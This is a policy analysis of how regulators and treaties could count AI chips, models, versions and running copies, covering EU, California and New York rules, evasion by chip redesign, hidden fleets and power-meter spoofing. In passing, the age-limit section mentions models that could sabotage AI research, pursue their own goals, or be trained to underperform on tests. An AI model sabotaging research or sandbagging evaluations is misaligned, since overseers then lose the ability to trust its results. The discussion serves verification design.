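The Horinger estimate also shows how much outsiders can learn without an inspection. Cottier and Bye used satellite images to identify the type, size and number of cooling units on each building, then calculated how much heat these could remove. They left out one zone of the campus, which has nearly identical buildings but few cooling towers. The cooling on the remaining four buildings could support 286 MW of hardware. Epoch AI then assumed that about 76% of the racks were full, which gives 216 MW, of which 170 MW was running in November. Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's own estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time to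 work out which chips probably filled the racks.

Every step of the estimate adds error. The 90% confidence interval for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, so satellites alone could not show whether the site complied with a limit of 100,000. Inspectors with a list of serial numbers could determine that in a few days. The same campus also has three defensible power figures, depending on whether the rule counts what the cooling can support, what the owner has installed or what is running.

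### Why an operation is not the same on every chip

Counting in H100-equivalents assumes that an operation is worth the same on any chip, but utilisation depends on memory, software and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. An H100-equivalent of Ascend chips therefore probably does less training in a month than a real H100.

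Some newer designs do not fit the measure. Groq's chips keep their working memory on the processor and have no high-bandwidth memory. The company Etched builds the operations of one family of models directly into the circuits, and FuriosaAI's chip works in larger steps than ordinary multiplication and addition. Total operations per second across these designs is a poor guide to how fast they would train or run a given model. These designs also complicate inspections. The commentary on the MIRI draft suggests that inspectors could recognise current AI chips partly by their large high-bandwidth memory, but this test would miss Groq's chips. MIRI's *Summary* of an earlier paper on verification says that chips specialised for running models would probably be inefficient at the main stage of training, but that a determined government might manage to train with them.

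### Chips made to fit the rule

When a rule uses a formula to define restricted chips, designers can see from it what to leave out. In October 2022, US export rules restricted chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for the Chinese market, keeping the processing speed but reducing the data exchange rate to 400 gigabytes per second. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s.

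A year later, the US government dropped the test for links and relied on total processing performance and performance per unit of chip area. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's processing speed but has larger memory that is about 20% faster. When a model writes text, the chip often has to wait for memory, so the H20 can do this work about as well as an H100 or better.

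Counting chips by memory speed instead of processing speed can change the total eightfold. Globaia, which republishes Epoch AI's data, lists 213,211 H20s at one Alibaba site in Zhangbei. They are equivalent to about 32,000 H100s by processing speed and about 255,000 by memory speed. A government worried about secret training runs might accept the first figure, but one worried about millions of AIs doing work should look at the second.

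Redesigns of this kind are easy to spot because Nvidia publishes the specifications, and a group of new products just below a legal threshold is a clear sign. Updating the rule takes longer. The A800 and H800 were on sale for about a year before the government closed the gap, and customers kept the chips they had bought. A treaty could shorten the delay by requiring approval for each new chip design before production, and by counting each chip by its highest score on several measures, such as processing speed, memory speed and link speed. The second method would overcount some harmless chips, but designers would have to make a chip worse on every measure to lower its count.

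### Hidden chips and small sites

Using smuggled or undeclared chips is the most direct way to cheat. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out that export controls assume officials can detect diversion through third countries and check how buyers use the chips, but provide no means of doing either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs checks on customers' identities to learn how Chinese companies get around the rules.

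How much smuggling matters depends on what the limit is for. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China produced for it, Huawei's output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. A US government that wants to preserve its lead could tolerate that much smuggling. Legal sales could matter more. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more capacity than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

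Losing track of chips matters much more for a ban on training runs, because a small hidden fleet is enough to break it. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 Ascend 910C chips. If inspectors lost track of just 1% of them, the missing chips could reach 10^24 FLOP in about four days. This is also why MIRI's researchers want to find chips that companies already own. Those chips will still matter when they are a small share of the total, because the danger depends on how many are unmonitored. World capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, today's chips will make up only about 9% of the total in two years, but that will still be millions of chips.

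Inspectors would look for a hidden fleet mainly through shipping and registration records. They could subtract registered and destroyed chips from the number that factories shipped, and investigate the remainder. Power and heat are less helpful. A fleet of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in a month using only 1.3 MW, and Epoch AI finds that sites below 100 MW are hard to detect. Chips could also report their location, which servers could check by timing the chips' replies, but according to MIRI's *Summary*, a well-resourced attacker could extract a chip's secret key and fake its position.

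A country could instead keep many sites just below the line. One hundred sites with 16 H100s each would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 18 days if they worked together at full efficiency, though slow connections between them would make it take longer. The MIRI treaty counts chips that share a task as one cluster wherever they are, and forbids owners from splitting a cluster or rotating chips among sites to avoid monitoring. But chips below the line stay outside the register, and governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to watch sales. The best evidence of such a scheme would be bulk purchases by related buyers and regular heavy traffic between the sites.

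The Sanders bill has a similar weakness. It combines sites only if they are adjacent or otherwise connected, so a company could try to run two 19 MW sites a few kilometres apart. Epoch AI would normally count these as one data centre, because its rule of thumb is to group buildings less than 10 km apart that have the same owner or operator, whether or not a network joins them. The bill's vague first condition might cover such a company, which is one argument for keeping that condition.

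Consumer hardware is a smaller problem for now. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card for gamers, has about a third of the H100's processing performance, so roughly 48 of them match 16 H100s. The gaming cards have far less memory and slower links, which makes large training runs awkward. When the US restricted the 4090's sale to China in 2023, Nvidia brought out a slightly slower version that was legal to export. Buying thousands of gaming cards leaves a trail of orders that would be missing if tens of thousands of volunteers each contributed one card.

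A small number of chips can also be dangerous for reasons unrelated to superintelligence. Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, reports on a company that later sold a satellite to Iran, which used it to target US bases. Sixteen A800s are equivalent to about five H100s, less than a third of the MIRI line. A limit on large clusters would not have affected that training, and lowering the line enough to include it would also cover many universities and small companies.

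### What the chips are doing

Most chips that run AI models can also train them, so even a perfect count of a country's chips does not show whether they are training models, serving customers or standing idle. Satellite images can show that a building is operating, but not whether its chips are training models or serving customers. In images of Horinger, for example, Cottier and Bye saw what appeared to be water vapour above a cooling tower, and coloured traces that suggest moving fans.

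Ownership also doesn't settle which company's limit a chip should count against. SpaceX's AI division owns the chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic and the software company Cursor use them as well. A limit on each company's hardware would have to count these chips against the owner, the users or both. An owner near the limit would have a reason to sell capacity to a friendly customer.

Electricity readings give a rough indication of AI training. Large training runs draw high power steadily for weeks, but so do climate simulations, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published study of how often power readings alone would raise a false alarm. Researchers have done better by adding data on network traffic and activity inside the chips. Their software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody was trying to fool it.

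The MIRI draft therefore calls for inspectors, cameras and meters inside the declared facilities. The agency could rerun a sample of the declared work on its own machines, or restrict the links between chips so that the chips can still serve customers but cannot easily train a large model together. Where these methods fail, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

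## Counting models and their versions

Inspectors could know exactly what every chip did last year and still disagree about how many models that work produced. Suppose a company trains for 90 days and saves a checkpoint every four hours, leaving it with 540 files that range from an early one that produces gibberish to the finished model. Its engineers then fine-tune the best checkpoint (train it a little further on selected examples) to make one version for programmers and another for hospitals. They compress both by storing each weight with fewer digits, to fit them on cheaper chips. They may also merge two versions by averaging their weights, or distil one into a smaller model. If the company publishes the weights, other people can make more versions in the same ways.

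*A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, examines when an altered model becomes a new one. It finds no objective answer, and mentions the ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship is still the same ship after every part has been replaced. Anyone drafting a limit on models therefore has to choose a definition, and each possible definition has weaknesses that developers can exploit.

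### What is one model?

A model can be defined as a single file. A computer can turn any file into a short fingerprint, which changes completely if anyone alters a single weight. Exact copies have the same fingerprint, so an auditor can recognise a known file in seconds. But a developer can add a tiny number to one weight and get a model with a new fingerprint and the same abilities, which makes a ban on a particular fingerprint useless. If every file required its own report, the company in the example would have to submit 540 of them.

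A model can also be defined as a family, meaning a training run and all its descendants. This keeps the list short and stops a developer from escaping a limit by making trivial changes, but it also lets a developer put a much stronger version under an old entry. Merged models can belong to two families at once, while a student model trained from scratch belongs to no older family, whatever it learned from its teacher.

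Customers mostly think of a model as a named product. Names are public and easy to count, but a company's marketing department controls them. The company can replace the weights behind a name, or sell the same weights under two names. A count of names also misses models that the company never sells.

### The EU counts families

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines count by model family. A model begins with its large pre-training run, and everything the provider later does to it, or has others do on its behalf, is part of the same model, however large the change and whether it comes before or after release. An earlier draft would have let a provider's own modifications create a new model, according to the law firm comparison in Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

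For as long as the model exists, the provider must keep its documentation up to date and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk, with more thorough checks at regular intervals and before important decisions. The provider must also keep a running total of the training compute. A company that pre-trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and adds 3 × 10^24 of reasoning training after release reaches 1.1 × 10^25, and must notify the Commission within two weeks.

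Family-wide counting can extend a later compliance deadline to new versions of an old model. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that providers of models on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. The Commission applies this extra time to such models throughout their life. Under the rule as written, a company that first sold a model in July 2025 and has kept improving it could still use the later deadline for its December 2026 version, while a competitor's weaker but newer model gets no extra time.

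### The one-third rule

Different rules apply when an outsider modifies the model. The outsider becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects its generality, abilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the original model's training compute. (A customer who fine-tunes a model through the original company's online service may not be the modifier at all, since the company still controls the weights.)

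If the original model was trained with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the one-third threshold is 8 × 10^24 FLOP. An outsider who uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP to modify it has no provider's duties, while one who uses 9 × 10^24 has to notify the Commission and take on the systemic-risk duties for the modified model. The new provider's documentation only has to cover the modification.

Outsiders who modify a model often don't know how much compute the original took. If they can't estimate it, their limit is one third of the legal threshold, which is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a systemic-risk model and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for any other general-purpose model. This can be much stricter than the normal limit of one third of the original's compute. For example, if a model not classed as systemic-risk took 6 × 10^24 FLOP, the normal limit would be 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about 60 times higher than the 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP allowed when the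 modifier doesn't know the original figure.

The rule also leaves a gap just below the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and an outsider modifies it with another 2 × 10^24. The modified model's total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the threshold, but the outsider added only 22% of the original compute and so is not its provider. The original company's own model is still below the threshold. Unless the Commission intervenes, nobody has systemic-risk duties for the modified model.

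#### A chain of small changes

The guidelines do not explain what happens when several outsiders modify a model in turn. In this example, four unconnected companies each add 7 × 10^24 FLOP to the model that started at 2.4 × 10^25:

| Company | Total afterwards (FLOP) | Its share of the model it received | All changes so far, as a share of the first model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3.1 × 10^25 | 29% | 29% |
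| Second | 3.8 × 10^25 | 23% | 58% |
| Third | 4.5 × 10^25 | 18% | 88% |
| Fourth | 5.2 × 10^25 | 16% | 117% |

None of the four companies increases the computation by more than a third, whether a regulator compares its work with the model it received or with the original. Yet together they put more computation into the model than its original developer did. The total can grow even faster if each company may add almost a third of what it receives, since four additions of 30% multiply the total by nearly 2.9.

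The Commission justifies the rule by arguing that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the risk. That argument applies equally to the whole chain. A better rule would add up all changes since the last version that a provider assessed, which would make the second company in the table responsible. That company might object that half the change was someone else's work, but it could at least learn about the earlier work before starting if every modifier had to record the fingerprint of the model it received and the compute it added.

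Small modifications can also matter a great deal. The reasoning training that made R1-Zero so much better at mathematics took only about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. An outsider who did the same to another company's model would be well below the Commission's limit of one third. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may exceed this limit at present, and calls the criterion mainly forward-looking.

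### Modified models in California and New York

California's SB 53 (2025) requires a frontier developer to publish a transparency report before it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large developers decide for themselves what counts as substantial, and must describe how they decide in a published safety framework. Two companies that make similar updates could therefore lawfully report at very different rates.

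New York adopted almost the same wording in *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act. The governor signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, and the law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

Neither state has an equivalent of the one-third rule. Both define a frontier developer by the compute it has used or intends to use, so anyone who fine-tunes another developer's frontier model seems to have no duties until their own computation passes 10^26 operations. Companies that only host or license other developers' models, or build applications on them, are not frontier developers in New York, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) points out.

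California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, was stricter about outsiders who modified a model. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. Lesser changes would have produced a "derivative", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that its derivatives did not cause disasters. Read literally, the definition of a derivative excluded fine-tuning that cost $10 million or less, which was probably a drafting mistake, since most fine-tuning is cheap.

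The rules produce different results when an outsider modifies a model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The table assumes that every modification costs more than $10 million.

| Outsider adds (FLOP) | New provider in the EU? | Frontier developer in California or New York? | New developer under SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^25 | No | No | No |
| 4 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| 7 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |
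| 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

SB 1047's fixed limit on modifications would have become stricter as models grew, from 30% of the compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations to 3% for one trained with 10^27. The EU's limit is one third of the original model's training compute, so an outsider could add 3 × 10^26 operations to a 10^27 model, three times the American threshold for a whole model, without becoming a provider in Europe. The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes proportionally more compute, so a fixed limit would penalise people who modify large models. The EU's approach treats modifiers fairly, but neither approach addresses small changes that remove a model's safeguards.

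### Models that never leave the company

A company's strongest version may be unreleased, so a count of products or releases can miss the model that matters most.

| Rule | Treatment of a model used only inside the company |
|---|---|
| EU guidelines | On the market if the company uses it in processes that are essential for a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU |
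| SB 53 | No public report; large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| RAISE Act, 2026 text | Much the same, with summaries going to a new state office |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text | Using the model counts as deploying it, with exceptions mainly for developing and testing |
| SB 1047 | The developer must assess the model before using it for anything except training, testing or complying with the law |

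The hardest case is a model that helps build its successor. SB 1047 exempted only training and evaluation of the model itself, so research on a successor would have required an assessment. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the original RAISE text, had a similarly narrow exemption for development. In Europe, a company could argue that its research is not yet essential to any product, and the Commission could argue that all the company's future products depend on it. California and New York do require large developers to explain how they manage the risks of internal use, but the office that receives their summaries learns only about risks they have assessed.

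### An age limit for research models

A rule can also limit the age of models instead of their number. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed that AI companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Nine months is the group's best guess. It wants to delay the point when a model can sabotage research or make the next model serve its own goals. It also expects companies to release new models to the public before using them in their own research, which would give society more time to react.

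The date a model finished training is easier to check than its test score. A score depends on the choice of tests and on how hard the testers try, and a company can train a model to do badly. To record the date, the company only has to give an auditor the model's fingerprint when training ends, and the auditor adds it to a list. Nine months later, the auditor takes the fingerprint of the file that the research department is running and looks for it on the list. The company can't register a file that doesn't exist yet, and it can't backdate an entry because the auditor keeps the list. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from a fingerprint, so even a rival government could hold the list.

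Checking what each model is used for is harder. Auditors would have to look at a newer model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research. The group thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. It would like exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to game.

#### When has a model finished training?

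Suppose a company finishes a model in January and improves its weights every month. If the rule treats all the versions as one model, as the EU does, the company could claim in October that its model is nine months old, even though it last updated the weights a week ago. An age limit therefore has to apply to each file of weights. Any change to the weights resets the age to zero, and in October the research department may use only the January file.

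Under this strict version, even repairing a security flaw in the weights would restart the clock. An exception for small repairs would be risky, since a modest amount of extra training can add a lot of ability. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no technique that could limit in advance how much a given amount of fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour, and doubt that one will appear soon. Without such a technique, an auditor would have to test each repaired version against the old one, which would raise the same difficulties as using scores.

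A company can also get more out of an old file by giving it better tools or more time on each problem. A newer model could write detailed instructions for the older one, which would break the rule, but auditors would have to find the evidence in the logs.

The AI Futures Project expects the rule to have its largest effect if AI progress becomes very fast. If a company produces a new generation every three months, a nine-month delay keeps its research department three generations behind. If AI assistance cuts the interval to one month, the department is nine generations behind. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to have little effect, which might make it easier for them to accept. In the group's modelling, too, the rule slows progress mostly at high levels of capability.

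### How many models would a regulator have to watch?

Fixed thresholds apply to more models every year. When the Commission explained its guidelines, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10^25 FLOP, in addition to the few already above it.

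If training runs of all sizes keep growing four- to fivefold a year, as the pre-training of the largest models has, they will be a hundred times larger after about three years. On this rough projection, about as many models would be above 10^25 around mid-2028 as were above 10^23 in 2025, or 200 to 330. A similar number would be above 10^26 around 2030. Smaller developers may not keep up, in which case the numbers would be lower.

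The definition of a model determines how many staff the regulator needs. Suppose that four people need four weeks to evaluate one model thoroughly, so a team can evaluate 13 a year. Evaluating 200 families once a year would take about 60 people. If each family had six important versions a year and the rule counted them separately, the regulator would need about 370 people.

CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the EU's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify. These discussions should limit the office's work somewhat, because one discussion can cover several of a company's models. California and New York limit their regulators' work by reserving most duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million, although a small company's model can be just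 as dangerous.

California also requires its Department of Technology to recommend every year, from January 2027, whether to update the state's definition of "frontier model". The department must consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

### Families and missile types

Family-wide counting resembles the nuclear treaties' practice of attributing the same number of warheads to every missile of a type, in that inspectors don't have to examine each one. However, START I multiplied the number attributed to a type by the number of launchers, while the EU counts a family as one model regardless of how many copies its owner runs.

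Models in the same family also differ more than missiles of the same type. A government needs years and visible flight tests to change a missile, while a developer can change a model in an afternoon. A rule that rates every version by the strongest ability found in any of them counts a small version for phones as much as the best one in the data centre. If the regulator tests only the first release, it will underestimate every improved version that follows.

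SALT II let a government avoid the higher count by building a visibly different type of missile. For a model, the closest equivalent is a training run that starts from random weights, which an auditor can recognise in the log. A distilled student would pass this test even if it could do almost everything its teacher can, so the rule would have to count students of a listed family as members of that family.

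Developers will also want credit for making a model safer, as START I gave credit for removing warheads. They might, for example, use training to remove a version's knowledge of biological weapons. But somebody with the weights might be able to train the knowledge back in, much as a government can put stored warheads back on its missiles. A regulator could give credit only if testers fail to restore the knowledge with a stated amount of fine-tuning.

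### How good a unit is a model?

Companies can list their models precisely and with almost no effort, and auditors can check every file on the list. Showing that the list is complete is much harder. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up about 671 gigabytes at eight bits each, so they fit on a portable drive, while the chips that trained them needed a data centre. An auditor looking for unlisted models therefore has to start from the company's records of chip time.

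A cap on the number of models would be easy to meet and might make things worse. A company allowed only three models could combine its specialised ones into fewer, more general ones, which would probably be more capable. One very strong model is also more dangerous than a hundred weak ones. Limiting the number of models is therefore a poor approach, but the model is still the best unit for testing, reporting and security duties, which have to apply to some identifiable object.

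Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest measuring how differently a model's versions behave to decide which ones need a new assessment. Testers could compare scores for different abilities, or compare answers question by question, since two versions can both score 80% while failing on different questions. Measuring behaviour tracks risk better than a rule based on compute, but it requires extensive testing of every version. Proxies such as the amount of compute and data used in fine-tuning would be faster and cheaper to use. Researchers would first have to test experimentally how well these proxies predict changes in behaviour, and governments would have to set the thresholds.

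#### Published weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, and nobody can know how many copies exist. A website can use a fingerprint of the weights to find unchanged copies, but this search misses any copy in which even one weight has been changed.

Legal powers over the original developer don't reach these copies. The European Commission can require a provider to recall a model from the market, which may remove the official download but not the files on other people's drives. SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut down only the copies of their models that they controlled. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that when New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act, she noted that a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated outsider could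 describe the limits of its own knowledge.

The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some requirements, but under conditions that make their copies impossible to count: the developer must let everyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. Models with systemic risk do not qualify, but a model may be below the systemic-risk threshold when its developer publishes it and exceed it after outsiders train it further.

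Publication helps with an age limit, because anyone can record the file's fingerprint and confirm the date. For most other limits, the only thing left to count is the act of publishing. Under START I, an owner could remove a silo from the count by destroying it in a way the other side could verify. No such procedure exists for a published file, so any testing has to happen before release, and the testers should assume that outsiders will fine-tune the model.

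## Counting running copies and the computing time they use

A model's weights do nothing until someone runs them, and their owner can run thousands of copies at once. In September 2026, OpenAI had about 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down. The agents proved that the equations can. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), this took 88 hours from the launch of the first agents and involved 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion tokens of output. If all 10,000 ran throughout, each wrote an average of about 41 tokens per second, and a single copy working at that rate would have taken about a century to write as much.

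A register of models would show this effort as one entry, or as two if it listed versions separately, because OpenAI switched the agents to a further trained version partway through. But the number of copies doesn't explain everything, since nearly 100 agents settled a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. A ceiling of 1,000 copies would have allowed this smaller effort but ruled out the larger one.

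Running this many copies is cheap compared with training the model. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems it tried would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the tokens for Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

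### What is one copy?

Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each producing 1,000 tokens per second. It can divide this output among many slow copies or a few fast ones:

| | Slow copies | Fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each copy | 50 tokens per second | 500 tokens per second |
| Number of copies | 2 million | 200,000 |
| Total output per second | 100 million tokens | 100 million tokens |
| Chip-hours per day | 2.4 million | 2.4 million |
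| Time for one copy to write a million tokens | 5.6 hours | 33 minutes |

If a treaty allowed 200,000 copies, the company could comply by running fewer copies, each at a higher speed. It would lose some output, because a chip usually produces fewer tokens in total when it works on fewer texts at once. But it might still prefer the faster copies, because a long proof or a difficult piece of software has many steps that depend on earlier ones, and extra copies can't do those steps in advance.

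Even at a fixed speed, the number of copies depends on how a copy is defined. A server holds one set of weights but can answer hundreds of people at once, so an inspector could count one copy or hundreds. Agents can also start other agents. If one agent starts 50 new helpers for ten minutes every hour, there are 51 copies at the peak and about nine on average, and 1,201 different copies have run by the end of the day.

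Copies can also pause. An agent waiting for a program to finish or a person to reply needs almost no computing, and the company can store its text on a disk. A limit that excludes paused copies would let a company keep a million tasks open and rotate them through 10,000 running copies, but a limit that includes them might also count every conversation that a customer abandoned last month. Several copies can share a context, the text a model is working from, so ten continuations of the same document could be counted as ten copies or as one copy considering ten answers.

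A drafter could settle each of these cases with a definition, but engineers could redesign their software to get around it in weeks. Alternatively, a rule could count every chip as running a fixed number of copies, as START I counted every missile of a type as carrying a fixed number of warheads. That rule would be stable, but only because it would in effect count chips.

### Tokens, operations and chip-hours

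Measures of total work avoid most of these problems. The simplest is the number of tokens, which companies already record because they charge customers by the token. But tokens from different models represent different amounts of work. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) puts the output of DeepSeek-R1 at up to roughly 10,000 tokens per second per chip, ten times the figure in the example above. A limit on tokens would therefore favour large models, which do more computation per token.

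Inference FLOP accounts for model size. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026), a paper on how models search for answers, applies the forward-pass figure of two operations per parameter to every token the model reads or writes. Reading can account for most of the total. An agent that reads 50,000 tokens of code and writes a 500-token correction has processed 101 times as many tokens as it wrote. However, software often saves and reuses the results of reading a text, so the formula can overstate the computation. The inspector also needs to know the number of active parameters, which many companies keep secret.

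Counting chip-hours requires no knowledge of the model. The company's scheduling software records which chips each job had and for how long, and an auditor can compare the total with the number of chips in the building. The hours have to be weighted by chip speed, and software improvements increase the work done in each hour every year.

OpenAI's account does not give the size of its model. If it had 200 billion active parameters and ran at 1,000 tokens per second per chip, writing the 130 billion tokens would have taken about 5 × 10^22 operations, or 36,000 chip-hours. The fleet of 100,000 chips could do that in 22 minutes. The operations come to about 1/200 of the EU's threshold for training compute, so adding them to the model's training total would make little difference.

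A rival government can't get these totals from an electricity meter. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* how much computation a company could hide from a perfect meter. The energy an operation takes depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the company controls. The company can do its declared work with less energy than the inspector has to allow for, then use the difference for hidden work.

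On Nvidia's A100 chips, the meter could not rule out hidden operations equal to 116% of the machine's capacity at the declared precision. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster number format. This is a worst-case bound, but a schedule designed to leave the energy total unchanged still hid at least 41%. Under much stricter conditions, including the right to rerun the declared work, the bound fell to about 6%.

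### Minimum shares for customers and safety

A limit can also apply to how a company divides its computing time. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed in August 2026 that "pacing" should mean moving resources away from automated AI research that poses severe risks. Those resources would go to serving users, building applications, and making AI models and society safer. The proposal would set thresholds for dangerous research first and encourage the shift only when a company crosses one.

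The AI Futures Project proposes fixed minimum shares instead:

| Use of computing | Example share | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for outside customers | At least 70% | The company may not train on the resulting data |
| Safety research | At least 25% | The company publishes the work or donates the computing to outside safety nonprofits |
| Everything else, including capability research | At most 5% | None |

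Most proposals for slowing AI leave companies with chips they may no longer use for research. Under this one, companies can keep using those chips to serve paying customers, and some chips go to safety work that needs a lot of computing, such as large experiments and monitoring other AIs. The group also argues that the government could not easily use the rule to punish a company it disliked, because the same percentages would apply to every frontier company. With a limit on estimated risk, the result would depend on an assessor's opinion, and bias would be hard to prove.

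If the customers' share is 100%, the rule becomes a pause, and the company has to leave idle any chips that customers don't need. The group sees this as a stopgap that the US government could impose with almost no preparation.

#### Why the safety work has to be public

The group expects most research to mix safety and capability work. A method for making a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and more useful. The company knows much more about its own research than a regulator does, so it could describe almost any project as safety work.

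The AI Futures Project therefore wants auditors to check whether the company has published the work. If a company used its safety share to make models more capable, it would pay for all the computing, and publication would give the results to its competitors. Other researchers could also notice if a supposed safety project was not about safety.

If companies had to publish everything, they would avoid using their best models and code in safety experiments, so the results might not apply to the systems that matter. The group would therefore allow agreed exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors to approve more. The auditors would see the complete records and make sure that any capability advance became public. The safety share would start at about 5%, low enough to be tolerable even if all of it went to capability research, and rise towards 25%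 if the arrangement worked.

The group considers one alternative competitive, in which auditors would judge whether work was really safety research, estimate how much it could improve the company's models, and adjust the required share accordingly. This would keep secrets inside the company, but it depends on the judgement that publication is meant to avoid.

#### How much would this slow progress?

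In its modelling, the AI Futures Project assumes that the shares take effect once AI can fully automate software engineering. It treats the 5% of the company's computing left for capability research as if it were 10%, because safety work will also produce some useful capability ideas. In Larsen and Dean's example, an unrestricted company uses 64% for capability research.

Most of the delay comes while models are still fairly weak, although more capable AIs could use the time better for safety research. The group would adjust the shares as capability measurements came in. It also estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped completely, so a purely American limit could provide only about a year of delay.

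A fixed percentage also allows more research as the company grows. Suppose a company has computing capacity equal to a million H100s, and its fleet grows 3.3-fold a year, as world capacity has. Its 5% would equal 50,000 H100s at first and about 545,000 two years later. Soon after that, the company would have as much computing for capability research as an unrestricted company has today. Drafters who want to hold research computing constant need an absolute ceiling or a percentage that falls every year.

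The percentage also needs a defined denominator. A company might have 95,000 H100s and 5,000 B200s, which are about 2.5 times as fast. If it gives all the B200s to its capability researchers, they use 5% of the chip-hours but 11.6% of the computing speed.

#### Evasions and auditors

A company could turn its customers' share of computing time into research by buying data back from a friendly customer or by training on its logs of ordinary customers' questions and the model's answers. The chips really are serving outsiders in both cases, so the AI Futures Project's proposed ban covers purchased AI-generated data, customer data and any other data kept from serving customers.

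*Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (2026) suggests that data stockpiled before a pause could be very valuable. Developers normally discard a model's practice attempts after each round of training, but the paper finds that what the model learned can be recovered from them. A ban on buying data would also need to cover data a company already has. Engineers could also keep making inference more efficient during a pause, so the same chips would produce more output when research resumed.

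The group wants outside or government auditors with the access of a privileged employee to check all this. They would confirm that the computing declared as serving customers really did so, and that none of the data came back into training. The group thinks that interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be sufficient if penalties were harsh enough. That seems optimistic for a 5% allowance, because shifting another 5% of computing to research would use twice the allowance, and few employees may see enough of the company's records to notice.

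### Telling training from inference

Some rules require only the simpler distinction between chips that train models and chips that run them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, lists this distinction among the things that can be verified now or soon. Later experiments support that view for companies that don't try to hide anything, and suggest it might also be possible to verify the distinction for companies that do.

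Training leaves physical traces because the chips have to calculate changes to the weights and then apply them. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) looked for these traces in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as temperature, power and memory use. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy on nine kinds of chip, but the chip's owner could falsify the readings unless the hardware prevented it. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) instead clamped a sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy.

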